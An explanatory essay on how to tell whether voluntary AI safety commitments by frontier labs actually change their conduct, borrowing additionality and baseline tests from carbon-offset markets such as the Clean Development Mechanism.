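# Judging whether voluntary AI safety commitments change what labs do

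## The pledges, and why keeping a promise does not show that it mattered

In voluntary AI safety commitments, companies that build advanced AI publicly promise to test, secure, document or hold back their systems where no law yet requires it. They have made such pledges to governments, in Washington in 2023 and 2026 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and have written others into their own policies. Outsiders can often get some idea of whether a company kept a pledge. It is much harder to establish whether the pledge changed what the company did, and a record of keeping it is not enough to show that.

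Suppose a company already tests every new AI model for dangerous abilities before release. It employs a testing team, its business customers ask for the results, and its managers consider an untested release a commercial risk. The company then pledges to test every new model before release. Over the next year, it releases four models and tests all four. It has kept its promise, but as far as anyone can tell, it would have run the same tests anyway.

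People who evaluate carbon offsets face the same problem when a landowner is paid to preserve a forest that nobody was going to cut down. They use the term additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the pledge. For an AI company, the counterfactual is what it would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe this, so an evaluator has to estimate it, and that estimate is the baseline. The company's practices on the day before it signed make a poor baseline, because companies change anyway. If the company had been adding a new kind of test every six months, the baseline should assume it would have continued to do so.

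Compliance means doing what the pledge says, whether or not the pledge was the reason. The company in the example complied fully, but on the facts given, its pledge had no additionality because it was restated practice, a promise to do what the company already did.

### The basic formula

For a single action, the effect of a pledge is a subtraction:

effect of the pledge = probability of the action with the pledge − probability of the action without it

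Both probabilities are for the same company over the same period. We cannot simply use companies that never signed to estimate the "without" probability, because whatever kept them from signing may also affect how they behave (a selection effect).

Suppose one pledge is to publish a summary of safety tests with each new model. Companies that make this pledge keep it 95% of the time, but they would have published the summary 90% of the time anyway, so the effect is 5 percentage points. Suppose another pledge is to give outside testers a full month with each model before release, which costs a month of sales. Companies keep this pledge only 60% of the time, but they would have given testers the month only 10% of the time without it. The effect is 50 points, ten times as large.

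With a hundred companies in each position, 95 keep the publishing pledge and five break it. The pledge leads five of those 95 to do something they would not otherwise have done, assuming it deters no company from an action it would have taken. Forty companies break the testing pledge, presumably getting bad press each time, but that pledge changes the conduct of 50 companies. A scorecard of kept and broken promises would rank the publishing pledge far ahead.

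If *c* is the rate of compliance and *b* is the baseline probability, the effect of a pledge is *c* − *b*. An evaluator who knows that *c* is 0.95 but doesn't know *b* can only say that the effect is between −0.05 and 0.95. The effect cannot exceed *c*, so a pledge that no signatory keeps has added nothing to the promised action, and checking compliance first can save a good deal of work. The effect also cannot exceed 1 − *b*. A promise to do something that was already 90% likely can add at most ten percentage points, even with full compliance. When a promise concerns an amount, such as the number of security staff or the weeks spent on testing, the effect is the expected amount with the pledge minus the expected amount without it.

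Published evidence bears mostly on *c*, and even that evidence is limited. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how far they had carried out their 2023 promises, and found that high scorers tended to be early signatories. This result is equally consistent with the pledge improving the companies that signed first and with the most careful companies being the readiest to sign. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still find a gap in the evidence on how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments. Part of the problem, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, is that the companies define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret the results.

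### The main pledges since 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the Biden administration, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The agreed text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight items, including red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Items that mention particular models apply only to ones more powerful than the best the company had already produced. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

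Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined on 12 September 2023. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. By then President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that built on the earlier promises, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

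Meanwhile, companies were writing their own pledges. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind their abilities. A document like the RSP, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, is called a safety framework. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Companies revise these frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the RSP up to May 2026, and the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause.

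The general idea came partly from outside the companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. METR predicted that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with "business as usual". This is a counterfactual claim, though METR put no number on it. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend the policies to replace regulation.

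At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the promise to have a framework restated what they were already doing. Signatories without a framework had far more to do. The Seoul text also repeated most of the 2023 list that several signatories had already agreed to in Washington, including red-teaming, information sharing and protection of unreleased models. In China, an industry alliance coordinated pledges by seventeen companies in December 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues.

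On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the latest large pledge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding". All six companies had signed at least one of the earlier pledges. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form or had committed to them before.

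### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. The level of ability that triggers the obligation is called a capability threshold, or tripwire. In the primer's main example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model that reaches this threshold may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

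Since nobody can run that experiment directly, developers use easier substitutes, such as questions on laboratory biology. If a model does badly on a task simpler than the dangerous one, it is probably some way from the threshold. Some companies also leave a margin by acting when tests suggest the threshold is near.

The early frameworks differed in how precisely they filled in this form. OpenAI's graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk, allowed release only at "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and ruled out further development of any model still at "critical". Anthropic's tied each band of capability to an AI Safety Level, or ASL, with stricter security and release standards at each step up. Google DeepMind's first version named the capability levels but let the company decide case by case which safeguards each one required. If the "then" half can be whatever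 the company judges appropriate at the time, it is difficult for an evaluator to name an action that the pledge required and the company would otherwise have skipped.

When a promise is conditional on a model reaching a threshold, a company can keep it by running its tests and doing nothing else until a model gets close. Even years of perfect compliance in that period give no direct evidence about what the company will do once the threshold is reached. The relevant comparison is between how likely the safeguard is to be in place at that point with the pledge and without it. The best evidence comes from binding cases, where keeping the pledge requires the company to do something it would rather not do. Such cases had begun to appear by 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because a test had triggered an early warning or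 because they could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

An if-then commitment can still have effects before its condition is met, because a company that expects to reach the threshold has to prepare. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic saying it had to "greatly ramp up hiring" in security and related teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. This hiring is evidence of work to comply, but judging the commitment's effect also requires estimating how much of it a fast-growing company would have done anyway.

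### Four ways a pledge can matter

A pledge can lead a company to do something it would never otherwise have done, to do something sooner than it would have, or to keep doing something it would later have dropped. It can also change what others do, whether or not it changes what the company itself does. The invented figures below show the probability that a company is taking some safety measure one year and three years after a pledge.

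| Effect | Whose conduct | After one year, with / without the pledge | After three years, with / without the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New action | The company that pledged | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| Action brought forward | The company that pledged | 90% / 20% | 95% / 95% |
| Action kept from lapsing | The company that pledged | 95% / 95% | 90% / 40% |
| Change in others | A rival that pledged nothing | 30% / 10% | 70% / 40% |

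An evaluator's verdict on a pledge depends heavily on when they measure its effect. If the pledge made a lab adopt a safety measure sooner than it otherwise would have, an evaluator who looks three years later will find no effect, although the measure may have covered every model released in the meantime. A pledge can also keep a lab from dropping something it already does, but an evaluator who stops after one year will dismiss that pledge as a restatement of existing practice. In the opening example, the company's promise to go on testing looks worthless while testing is cheap and customers want it. If a rival later started releasing models a month sooner by skipping tests, the same promise might be the reason the company kept its testing team.

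There is some testimony from inside Anthropic for the first three effects. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He believes that without something very like the RSP, the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get a model to break its rules. The resistance concerns a narrow set of uses, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons. It took work from many teams with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate. This is a direct claim of a new action. Karnofsky's stake in the policy's reputation counts against the claim, but he also criticizes other parts of the policy and is unsure whether this goal deserved all the effort it received.

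Karnofsky makes a more modest claim about security. He thinks the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively and pay more attention to protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A company already has commercial reasons to guard its most valuable files, so much of this looks like work Anthropic would have done later anyway. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security. If so, an evaluator who counted only the promised measures would overstate the gain, because some of that effort would otherwise have gone into ordinary security.

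A small piece of evidence on whether commitments keep safeguards from lapsing comes from how Anthropic staff discuss loosening them. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky says that since then, staff discussing whether to loosen a safeguard have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They can still go ahead, but having to explain the change is a burden they would not face without the published commitment.

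Effects on others, or spillovers, may be the largest effects of a pledge, and they are the hardest to attribute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, that eleven others have since adopted similar ones, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic may not have caused the other eleven to act, since METR was pitching the same idea to several developers in 2023 and the Seoul signatories had promised governments that they would write frameworks. To whatever extent Anthropic's policy did influence its rivals, it also made them a poor comparison group. An evaluator who compared Anthropic with companies that had copied it would find little difference and wrongly conclude that the pledge had done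 nothing.

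## How carbon markets test whether a project would have happened anyway

An offset credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project is supposed to have kept out of the air. A company with a legal limit on its emissions can buy the credit and emit one tonne over the limit.

Suppose a wind farm in India sells 100,000 credits to a steelworks in Germany, which lets the steelworks emit an extra 100,000 tonnes. If the developer built the farm only because of the credit money, the farm cuts emissions by the same amount and the total stays the same. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, the credits caused no cut, so total emissions end up 100,000 tonnes higher than if nobody had issued the credits.

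The largest offset scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), was created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. A developer who wanted credits had to argue in writing that the project was additional, meaning that it would not have happened without them. The document then went to the host government, an accredited auditor and finally the CDM's Executive Board. The CDM no longer takes new applications, but according to VoxDev, the Paris Agreement's carbon market and new schemes in China and India allow trading under similar rules.

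The UN climate secretariat's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (UNFCCC, 2012) sets out the order of the tests. Developers first check what the law requires, then do an investment analysis or a barrier analysis, and finally look at common practice. A project that is the first of its kind in its area can skip most of these tests.

Developers also have to show that they had the CDM in mind when they decided to invest. Evidence of this was weak in the early years. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, reports that only 36% of projects seeking credits retroactively offered any, and that some developers had reportedly backdated documents. From August 2008, developers had to notify the authorities within 180 days of starting. The same check for an AI pledge would compare the date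 of the pledge with the date of the lab's decision. If a lab approved its testing team in March and signed a pledge in July, the pledge did not cause the approval, unless the lab already knew in March that the pledge was coming. Passing this check does little to show that the credits or the pledge made a difference, since a developer who doesn't need the credits can also file the notice on time.

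### Legal requirement

The first formal test excludes whatever the law already requires. The developer lists realistic alternatives to the project that comply with current law, and if there are none, the project is not additional. The part of a project, or of a promise, that goes beyond legal requirements is called regulatory surplus.

The evidence is mostly statutes, permits and records of enforcement. Governments have more opportunity than developers to game this test, because they write the laws. If evaluators count a new clean-energy law in the baseline, the country loses credits by passing it, so its government has a reason not to. If they leave the law out, credits go to projects that exist because of the law. The CDM's board let developers leave out clean-energy policies adopted after 2001 when they set baselines. Cames and colleagues think developers should have to count these policies,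 because issuing false credits is probably a larger risk than discouraging good laws. They also cite a statistical study that raised the possibility that China had lowered its guaranteed prices for wind power to keep wind farms eligible.

For an AI pledge, the evaluator subtracts whatever the law required of the company when it acted, in every place where it sells its models. The evaluator subtracts more as laws come to require what labs had pledged. A company could game the test by pledging to do what a law will require six months later, so the evaluator should also check for laws that had passed but not yet taken effect.

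### Investment analysis

More than three quarters of CDM projects relied on investment analysis. The developer calculates the yearly return the project would earn without credits and compares it with a benchmark, the lowest return that investors would supposedly accept. If the benchmark is 8% and a wind farm would earn 6.5%, the developer argues that nobody would build it without credits. Many developers then add the expected income from credits to show that the return rises above the benchmark.

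The calculation uses building costs, electricity prices, expected output and future credit prices, all supplied by the developer. Cames and colleagues examined wind farms in China, nearly all of which used a government benchmark return of 8%. Most reported returns of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. With credits included, very few farms were just below 8% and many were just above it. About 70 farms exceeded the benchmark by assuming credit prices as high as €17, when the median assumption across all registered projects was €10. In Vietnam, over half of the hydropower projects in the analysis would have missed their benchmarks at a credit price of €10.

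Some of this bunching could be innocent, since developers whose projects fell short even with credits may never have applied. The choice of credit prices is harder to explain innocently. Some developers also admitted giving different figures to the CDM and to their lenders.

The paperwork improved, with over 80% of a later sample of projects giving detailed figures, compared with fewer than half in 2007. But the auditors still knew much less than the developers about what each project would really cost and earn. Credits also typically raised a wind farm's return by two or three percentage points, and modest changes in a few other assumptions could change the estimated return by just as much, so it was weak evidence of whether a project needed the credits.

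For AI, the equivalent test is whether a safety measure would have paid for itself without the pledge. Protecting model weights and testing for embarrassing failures probably would have, but giving outside testers an extra month probably would not. An evaluator would want to see budgets, hiring plans and the terms that large customers demand. A lab that wants its pledge to look important has a reason to exaggerate what the measure cost, much as the wind developers did. Given the two sets of figures in that case, if a lab describes a security programme to the government as a costly concession, the evaluator should check how it described the same programme to investors.

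### Barrier analysis

A developer could instead argue that the project faced a barrier other than poor returns, such as a lack of trained staff or a bank's reluctance to fund unfamiliar equipment. The developer had to show that the barrier would stop the project but not every alternative to it, and that CDM status would help overcome the barrier.

In the early years, much of the evidence was anecdotal. Every investment faces some obstacle, and some market participants claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered. Developers often failed to explain how the credits helped with the obstacle they had named. Cames and colleagues give the example of a wind farm threatened by sandstorms, whose developer would need to explain why the money from credits was enough to make up for the risk of damage. In late 2009, the board told developers to put a price on any barrier that money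 could overcome and include it in the investment analysis instead. The share of projects that relied on barriers without an investment analysis fell from about 24% before 2010 to 1% or 2% afterwards.

Holden Karnofsky's claim that a public goal got Anthropic's teams to cooperate on jailbreak resistance is a barrier argument. The remedy he describes fits the obstacle, which many CDM applications could not show. An evaluator could still follow the board's reform and ask for a number, such as how many weeks of work those teams put in before and after the company declared the goal.

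### Common practice

Large projects also had to show that similar ones were not already widespread. Under guidelines from 2011, a developer counted the plants in the country with between half and one and a half times the project's output, then worked out how many used a similar technology. If more than three plants did, and they made up more than 20% of the total, the project counted as common practice and failed the test. Cames and colleagues prefer this test to the investment and barrier tests because it relies on facts about a whole sector rather than anyone's account of their motives.

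Developers gamed the common practice test by choosing the comparison group. In a sample of 30 projects, 24 drew the group from an area smaller than the country. Developers could also call a technology "different" because its unit costs differed by 20%. The rules excluded other CDM projects from the count, so if every wind farm in a country applied for credits, wind power could never become common practice, however profitable it was. Nine of the 30 developers argued that their plants must need the CDM because all similar plants were in it or applying to it.

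The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts everything that exists or only what is new. Wind might supply 1% of a country's electricity and still make up a large share of the power plants built in the past two years. Recent construction is the better guide to what a developer would do next. Because a practice can spread across the AI industry within a year, an evaluator of AI commitments should look at the latest releases.

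For an AI pledge, the test is whether developers who never promised a practice follow it anyway. The difficulty with excluding CDM projects is worse here, because all six signatories of the 2026 White House accord had already joined at least one earlier pledge. Leaving out every company that has promised something similar would remove nearly all the large developers, while keeping them in would make a practice that spread because of the pledges look as though it was always normal. The CDM's thresholds would not work well either, since two labs out of six are a third of the field but still too few to satisfy the rule of more than three.

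### Projects that would have gone ahead anyway

The best evidence on whether these tests picked the right projects comes from wind power in India. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for CDM credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one in the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and further from the electricity grid, rather than estimating what the registered farm would have earned without credits. They reasoned that if the worse farm went ahead without credits, the better one would have too.

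In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat with CDM support. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away without CDM support. The smaller farm's site would yield about 5% less power per megawatt installed and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Calel and colleagues found such a match for 257 of the 476 registered farms, and those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits. These figures are minimums, because a farm could have been viable without credits and still have had no obviously worse neighbour. They then compared the board's choices with 1,000 lottery draws, each of which picked the same number of farms each year at random. In 996 of the draws, fewer credits went to farms that clearly didn't need them than under the board's choices.

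Hidden costs may have made the registered farms less profitable than they looked, so Calel and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they looked at about 200 approved applications that had no matching wind farm, possibly because the projects were unprofitable even with credits. If hidden costs were distorting the results, the method should have labelled many of these projects as clearly viable, but it did so for only 6.8%. Second, they tried a stricter comparison, in which the unsupported farm had to be at least twice as far from the grid as the registered one, with no more than half the capacity and half the output per megawatt. More than 5 million credits still went to farms that failed this test, down from about 27 million under the original comparison.

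The same reasoning could work for AI pledges. Suppose a lab runs safety tests even though it signed no pledge and has fewer customers asking for the tests than a signatory does. That is good evidence that the signatory would have run them without its pledge, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how likely that was. The argument fails if the lab that didn't sign was copying the signatories.

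Cames and colleagues judged the CDM as a whole more harshly. They reviewed the main project types, which covered 85% of the credits expected between 2013 and 2020, and assessed how likely each type was to be additional and to avoid overstating its emission reductions. They rated 85% of the projects and 73% of the credits as having a low likelihood of meeting both conditions, and only 2% of projects and 7% of credits as having a high likelihood. These are expert judgements about types of project, so they are weaker evidence about any individual wind farm than the Indian comparison is.

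The International Emissions Trading Association, an industry group, argued in a letter to the researchers that the CDM's benefits far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved (IETA, 2017). Cames and colleagues agree that several rules got better and that the scheme brought money and technology to poorer countries. But the mix of projects had got worse. In 2007, about two thirds of the credits came from projects with no other source of income. For 2013 to 2020, the expected share was under a quarter.

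### Inflated baselines

A project can be additional and still earn far too many credits. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, use a simple formula for the real reduction:

real reduction = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next valley. An invented example shows how much depends on the baseline. A project protects a forest holding 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. As the baseline, the developer forecasts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares over five years without protection. In similar unprotected forests, loggers actually clear the equivalent of 400 hectares.

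| | With the developer's forecast | With the observed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing without the project | 1,000 ha = 500,000 t | 400 ha = 200,000 t |
| Clearing with the project | 300 ha = 150,000 t | 300 ha = 150,000 t |
| Clearing pushed elsewhere | 40 ha = 20,000 t | 40 ha = 20,000 t |
| Reduction | 330,000 t | 30,000 t |

Only 9% of the project's 330,000 credits represent real reductions. If buyers use all of the credits to emit more, total emissions rise by 300,000 tonnes.

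A lab can inflate a baseline in the same way. Suppose it tested each model for two weeks in 2024 and was already lengthening its tests fast enough to reach ten weeks by 2026. It pledges twelve weeks by 2026 and delivers them. The pledge added ten weeks of testing per model compared with 2024, but only two compared with the trend. If the lab found the testers by taking them off other safety work, some of those two weeks are leakage.

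Baselines also go out of date. A CDM project could renew its credits every seven years for up to 21 years, and nobody had to reconsider at renewal whether the developer would have done the work by then anyway. A factory that would have upgraded its equipment in year eight could keep earning credits for the upgrade until year 21. Similarly, a pledge that brings a safety measure forward by a year deserves credit only for that year.

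Forest projects show how large the error can be. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 project sites in six countries. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the site before the project began. They used later deforestation in the blend to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had reduced it did so by much less than their developers claimed. The developers had fixed their baselines in advance, largely from past trends in areas they chose themselves, and deforestation in the control areas was lower than they had forecast.

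Verra runs the registry that lists these projects, and its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects, among other things, that the registry held 93 such projects and that the study left out two of the 26 it claimed to cover. Verra has an obvious interest in defending the credits, but a sample of that size does leave room for doubt about the projects outside it. A separate research team studied a partly overlapping set of projects with a different method, and Probst and colleagues compared the results. For the 26 projects that both teams had assessed, West's team estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other team estimated 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated, at 0.4. So the two teams agree that most of the credits were false but often disagree about which projects were the worst. An estimate of what a single lab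 would have done without its commitment is likely to be at least that uncertain.

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, which had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued to date. They estimate that 812 million of those credits did not represent real emissions reductions.

| Project type | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
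| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

They count the last two types as zero, which may be a little harsh, since a study can miss a small effect. But several of the studies checked only some of the ways a project can earn too many credits, so the total may be too high.

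In one of the cookstove studies, a randomised trial in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. About 40% of the households with a new stove also kept using the old one. An evaluator who counts published safety frameworks could likewise overstate the effect of AI pledges if labs keep following their old release procedures alongside the new frameworks.

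### Adverse selection and perverse incentives

When a scheme offers the same reward to everyone who meets a standard, it attracts those who find the standard easiest to meet. Economists call this adverse selection, and California's forest credits are a clear example. The rules often set the baseline at the regional average carbon per hectare for that type of forest. One study in Probst and colleagues' review looked at 90 projects and found that their owners had already been cutting less timber than average for decades. Their land held more carbon than the baseline from the start, so they could earn credits without changing how they managed it.

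A pledge to test AI models before release would attract labs in the same way. Labs that already have testing teams could sign at no extra cost, while the others would have to hire a team or stay out. Because of this selection effect, each lab's own record and trend are a more reliable baseline than the industry average.

HFC-23 projects went wrong in another way. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant called HCFC-22, and it warms the planet about 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant can burn it cheaply and earn thousands of credits per tonne. Nineteen plants joined the CDM, and by the end of 2013 they had received 516 million credits, 36% of the total. These projects were almost certainly additional, because no plant in a developing country had the equipment to burn the gas before the CDM, and burning it brought in hardly any other income.

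Plants that earned carbon credits for burning waste gas could earn more by producing more of it. Two plants in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) produced less waste gas in periods when they could not claim credits. In Russia, under a sister scheme, plants abruptly raised their output of waste gas when more gas began to earn more credits. Output of one such gas, SF6, reached as much as 85 times the standard international estimate. The CDM's board eventually fixed the baseline at a low rate of waste, whatever a plant actually produced, but most plants never used the new rule because demand for credits had collapsed.

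A lab could likewise make its baseline look worse so that its pledge appears to change more. It might announce an aggressive release date and then present a delay as restraint, or hold back a finished safeguard until it signs the pledge. Evaluators can guard against this by taking the baseline from records made before anyone at the lab knew about the pledge.

### Standardised tests or case by case

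Regulators can judge each project individually or set one rule for a whole class of projects. CDM regulators tried both. For the class-wide rules, they published lists of technologies that automatically counted as additional, and they let countries set standard baselines for entire sectors.

Supporters of standard rules argue that they are easy to apply and leave developers less to manipulate, since nobody has to guess at an investor's private forecasts. They also treat similar projects alike, which matters when there are thousands of them. The argument against them is that sectors differ too much. A 20% market share means something different when a factory has two technologies to choose from than when a power company has ten. Standard figures also go out of date, and an average baseline let the Californian forest owners collect credits for land they were already managing carefully.

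Much of the trouble came from making the standard optional. In Burundi, the approved standard for cookstove projects assumed that a city dweller burned 1.5 tonnes of non-renewable wood a year. One programme there had a more recent survey that put the figure at 1.21 tonnes. A developer with that survey would use the standard instead, but one whose survey came out above 1.5 tonnes would use the survey. An optional standard therefore tends to add false credits without removing any.

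Cames and colleagues would drop barrier analysis as a separate test, keep investment analysis only where credits make a large difference to a project's finances, and give more weight to common practice, with rules written for each sector. They would also limit credits mainly to types of project likely to be additional. Probst and colleagues suggest a similar limit.

Sorting by type first would also help with AI pledges. HFC-23 destruction would not have happened without carbon credits, because it earned almost nothing otherwise, but it cost little and the credits brought a large reward. Most wind farms would have been built anyway, because they sold electricity and the credits were a small extra. Similarly, a pledge is most likely to change what a lab does when the measure has little commercial value and taking it would hurt the lab less than the embarrassment of breaking the promise. Publishing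 unflattering test results might qualify. If a measure is already good business, the lab will probably take it anyway, and if it would make the lab lose its lead over a rival, the pressure from a pledge may be too small to matter. After sorting the pledges, the evaluator can examine each one individually, because there are few labs.

### Where the analogy fails

Calel and colleagues could compare 476 registered wind farms with 870 others, but the White House accord of 2026 has six signatories and very few comparable companies outside it. No statistical method will show much about so few companies, which means an evaluator has to rely more on dates, documents and testimony than carbon researchers do.

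AI safety commitments also lack a common unit. Emissions reductions from wind farms, forests and refrigerant plants can all be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Probst and colleagues could add them up and conclude that about one credit in six represented a real reduction. Nobody knows how many weeks of testing are worth as much as a more secure data centre. A pledge with eight promises therefore needs eight separate verdicts, and any overall score will depend on how the evaluator weighs them.

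Nobody issues credits for AI safety pledges. A lab therefore has less temptation to exaggerate, because it doesn't earn more money for each extra unit of safety it claims, but it also doesn't have to file a document defending its baseline or open its accounts to an accredited auditor. A redundant pledge leaves the world roughly as it was, whereas a false carbon credit permits someone to emit another tonne. The pledge becomes more like a false credit if a government accepts it in place of a law that would have done more.

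The CDM's tests mainly assessed whether a project would have started anyway, but some AI pledges are meant to keep a lab doing something it already does. Such a pledge would fail both the investment analysis and common practice tests on the day the lab signed it, because the practice is already affordable and widespread. Carbon markets have some experience with this problem. Cames and colleagues advised buyers to favour existing projects that might shut down without credit money, such as those that burn off methane from landfills. Forest protection is an even closer parallel, since the trees are already standing and the benefit is preventing a loss that might never have happened. Researchers can at least watch unprotected forest nearby to see whether it is logged. The equivalent for an AI pledge is to wait until commercial pressure makes the practice expensive, then see whether labs that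 made no such pledge abandon it first.

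## Breaking a pledge into claims that can be checked

A pledge usually contains many promises, and an evaluator has to separate them before asking whether any changed what a company did. Under the heading of red-teaming, for instance, the first companies to sign the White House commitments promised to test new models, bring in independent experts, advance research into how AI systems reach decisions, and publish their procedures. A company could have been testing its models for years without ever having considered publishing its procedures.

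For each sentence of the pledge, the evaluator writes down who must act, what they must do, which models the promise covers, what triggers it, the deadline, the evidence the company will provide, and any exceptions. Here is the result for the testing promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which seven companies agreed to in July.

| Field | The testing promise |
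|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that signed |
| Action | Develop a detailed red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts |
| Scope | New models more powerful than the current industry frontier |
| Trigger | A major public release |
| Deadline | None |
| Evidence | A public report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial testing |
| Exceptions | Findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish |

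Because the trigger is a public release, a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to test it. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI analysis by Ee and O'Brien, pointed out that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. They also did not say whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. A company that found a serious flaw and released the model anyway would have kept this promise. The claim to check is therefore that the company tests its major new models with outside help, which is much weaker than a claim that it releases only safe ones.

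The evaluator should work from a pledge's detailed text, because announcements often promise more. The White House announcement referred broadly to helping users know when content was AI-generated. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the detailed promise covers only audio and visual content, so a company that did nothing about AI-written text would not have broken it.

Some sentences in a pledge contain almost nothing that can be checked. In the seventh item, for example, the companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", with no amount or date. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used 30 indicators to score the signatories, and anyone who builds such a list has to decide what a company must do to meet a commitment this vague.

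### Sorting the claims

The evaluator then sorts each claim by what the company was already doing when it made the pledge. If the company was doing the same thing for the same models and had publicly said so, the claim is restated practice. If it was doing the same thing but had never publicly committed to it, the pledge put the practice in writing for the first time. If it was doing it for fewer models or less thoroughly, the claim is an extension. Otherwise, the claim is a new action.

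The July 2023 text has a plausible example of each:

| Kind of claim | Likely example |
|---|---|
| Restated practice | Developing AI to help with society's greatest challenges |
| Practice put in writing for the first time | Letting only staff who need model weights for their jobs have access to them |
| Extension of a practice | Adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws |
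| New action | Setting up a forum where companies develop shared safety standards |

These are guesses from the wording, and evidence about a particular company could change any of them. A company with no bug bounty programme would have to take a new action by creating one. Still, the wording is sometimes useful evidence. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights consistently with how they protected their most valuable trade secrets, so each company's existing security set the standard. At Seoul, the signatories described most of the 2023 list as "current best practices", which suggests that at least some of them were already following it.

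A new action can still have no additionality. According to Ee and O'Brien, four of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) started the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the pledge. This fits the promise to establish or join a forum, but four large companies are unlikely to have organised one in five days. They may have planned it because they knew the pledge was coming, or they may have pledged something they were already going to do. The other three signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were not founders, so an evaluator would have to check whether they joined later or joined a different forum.

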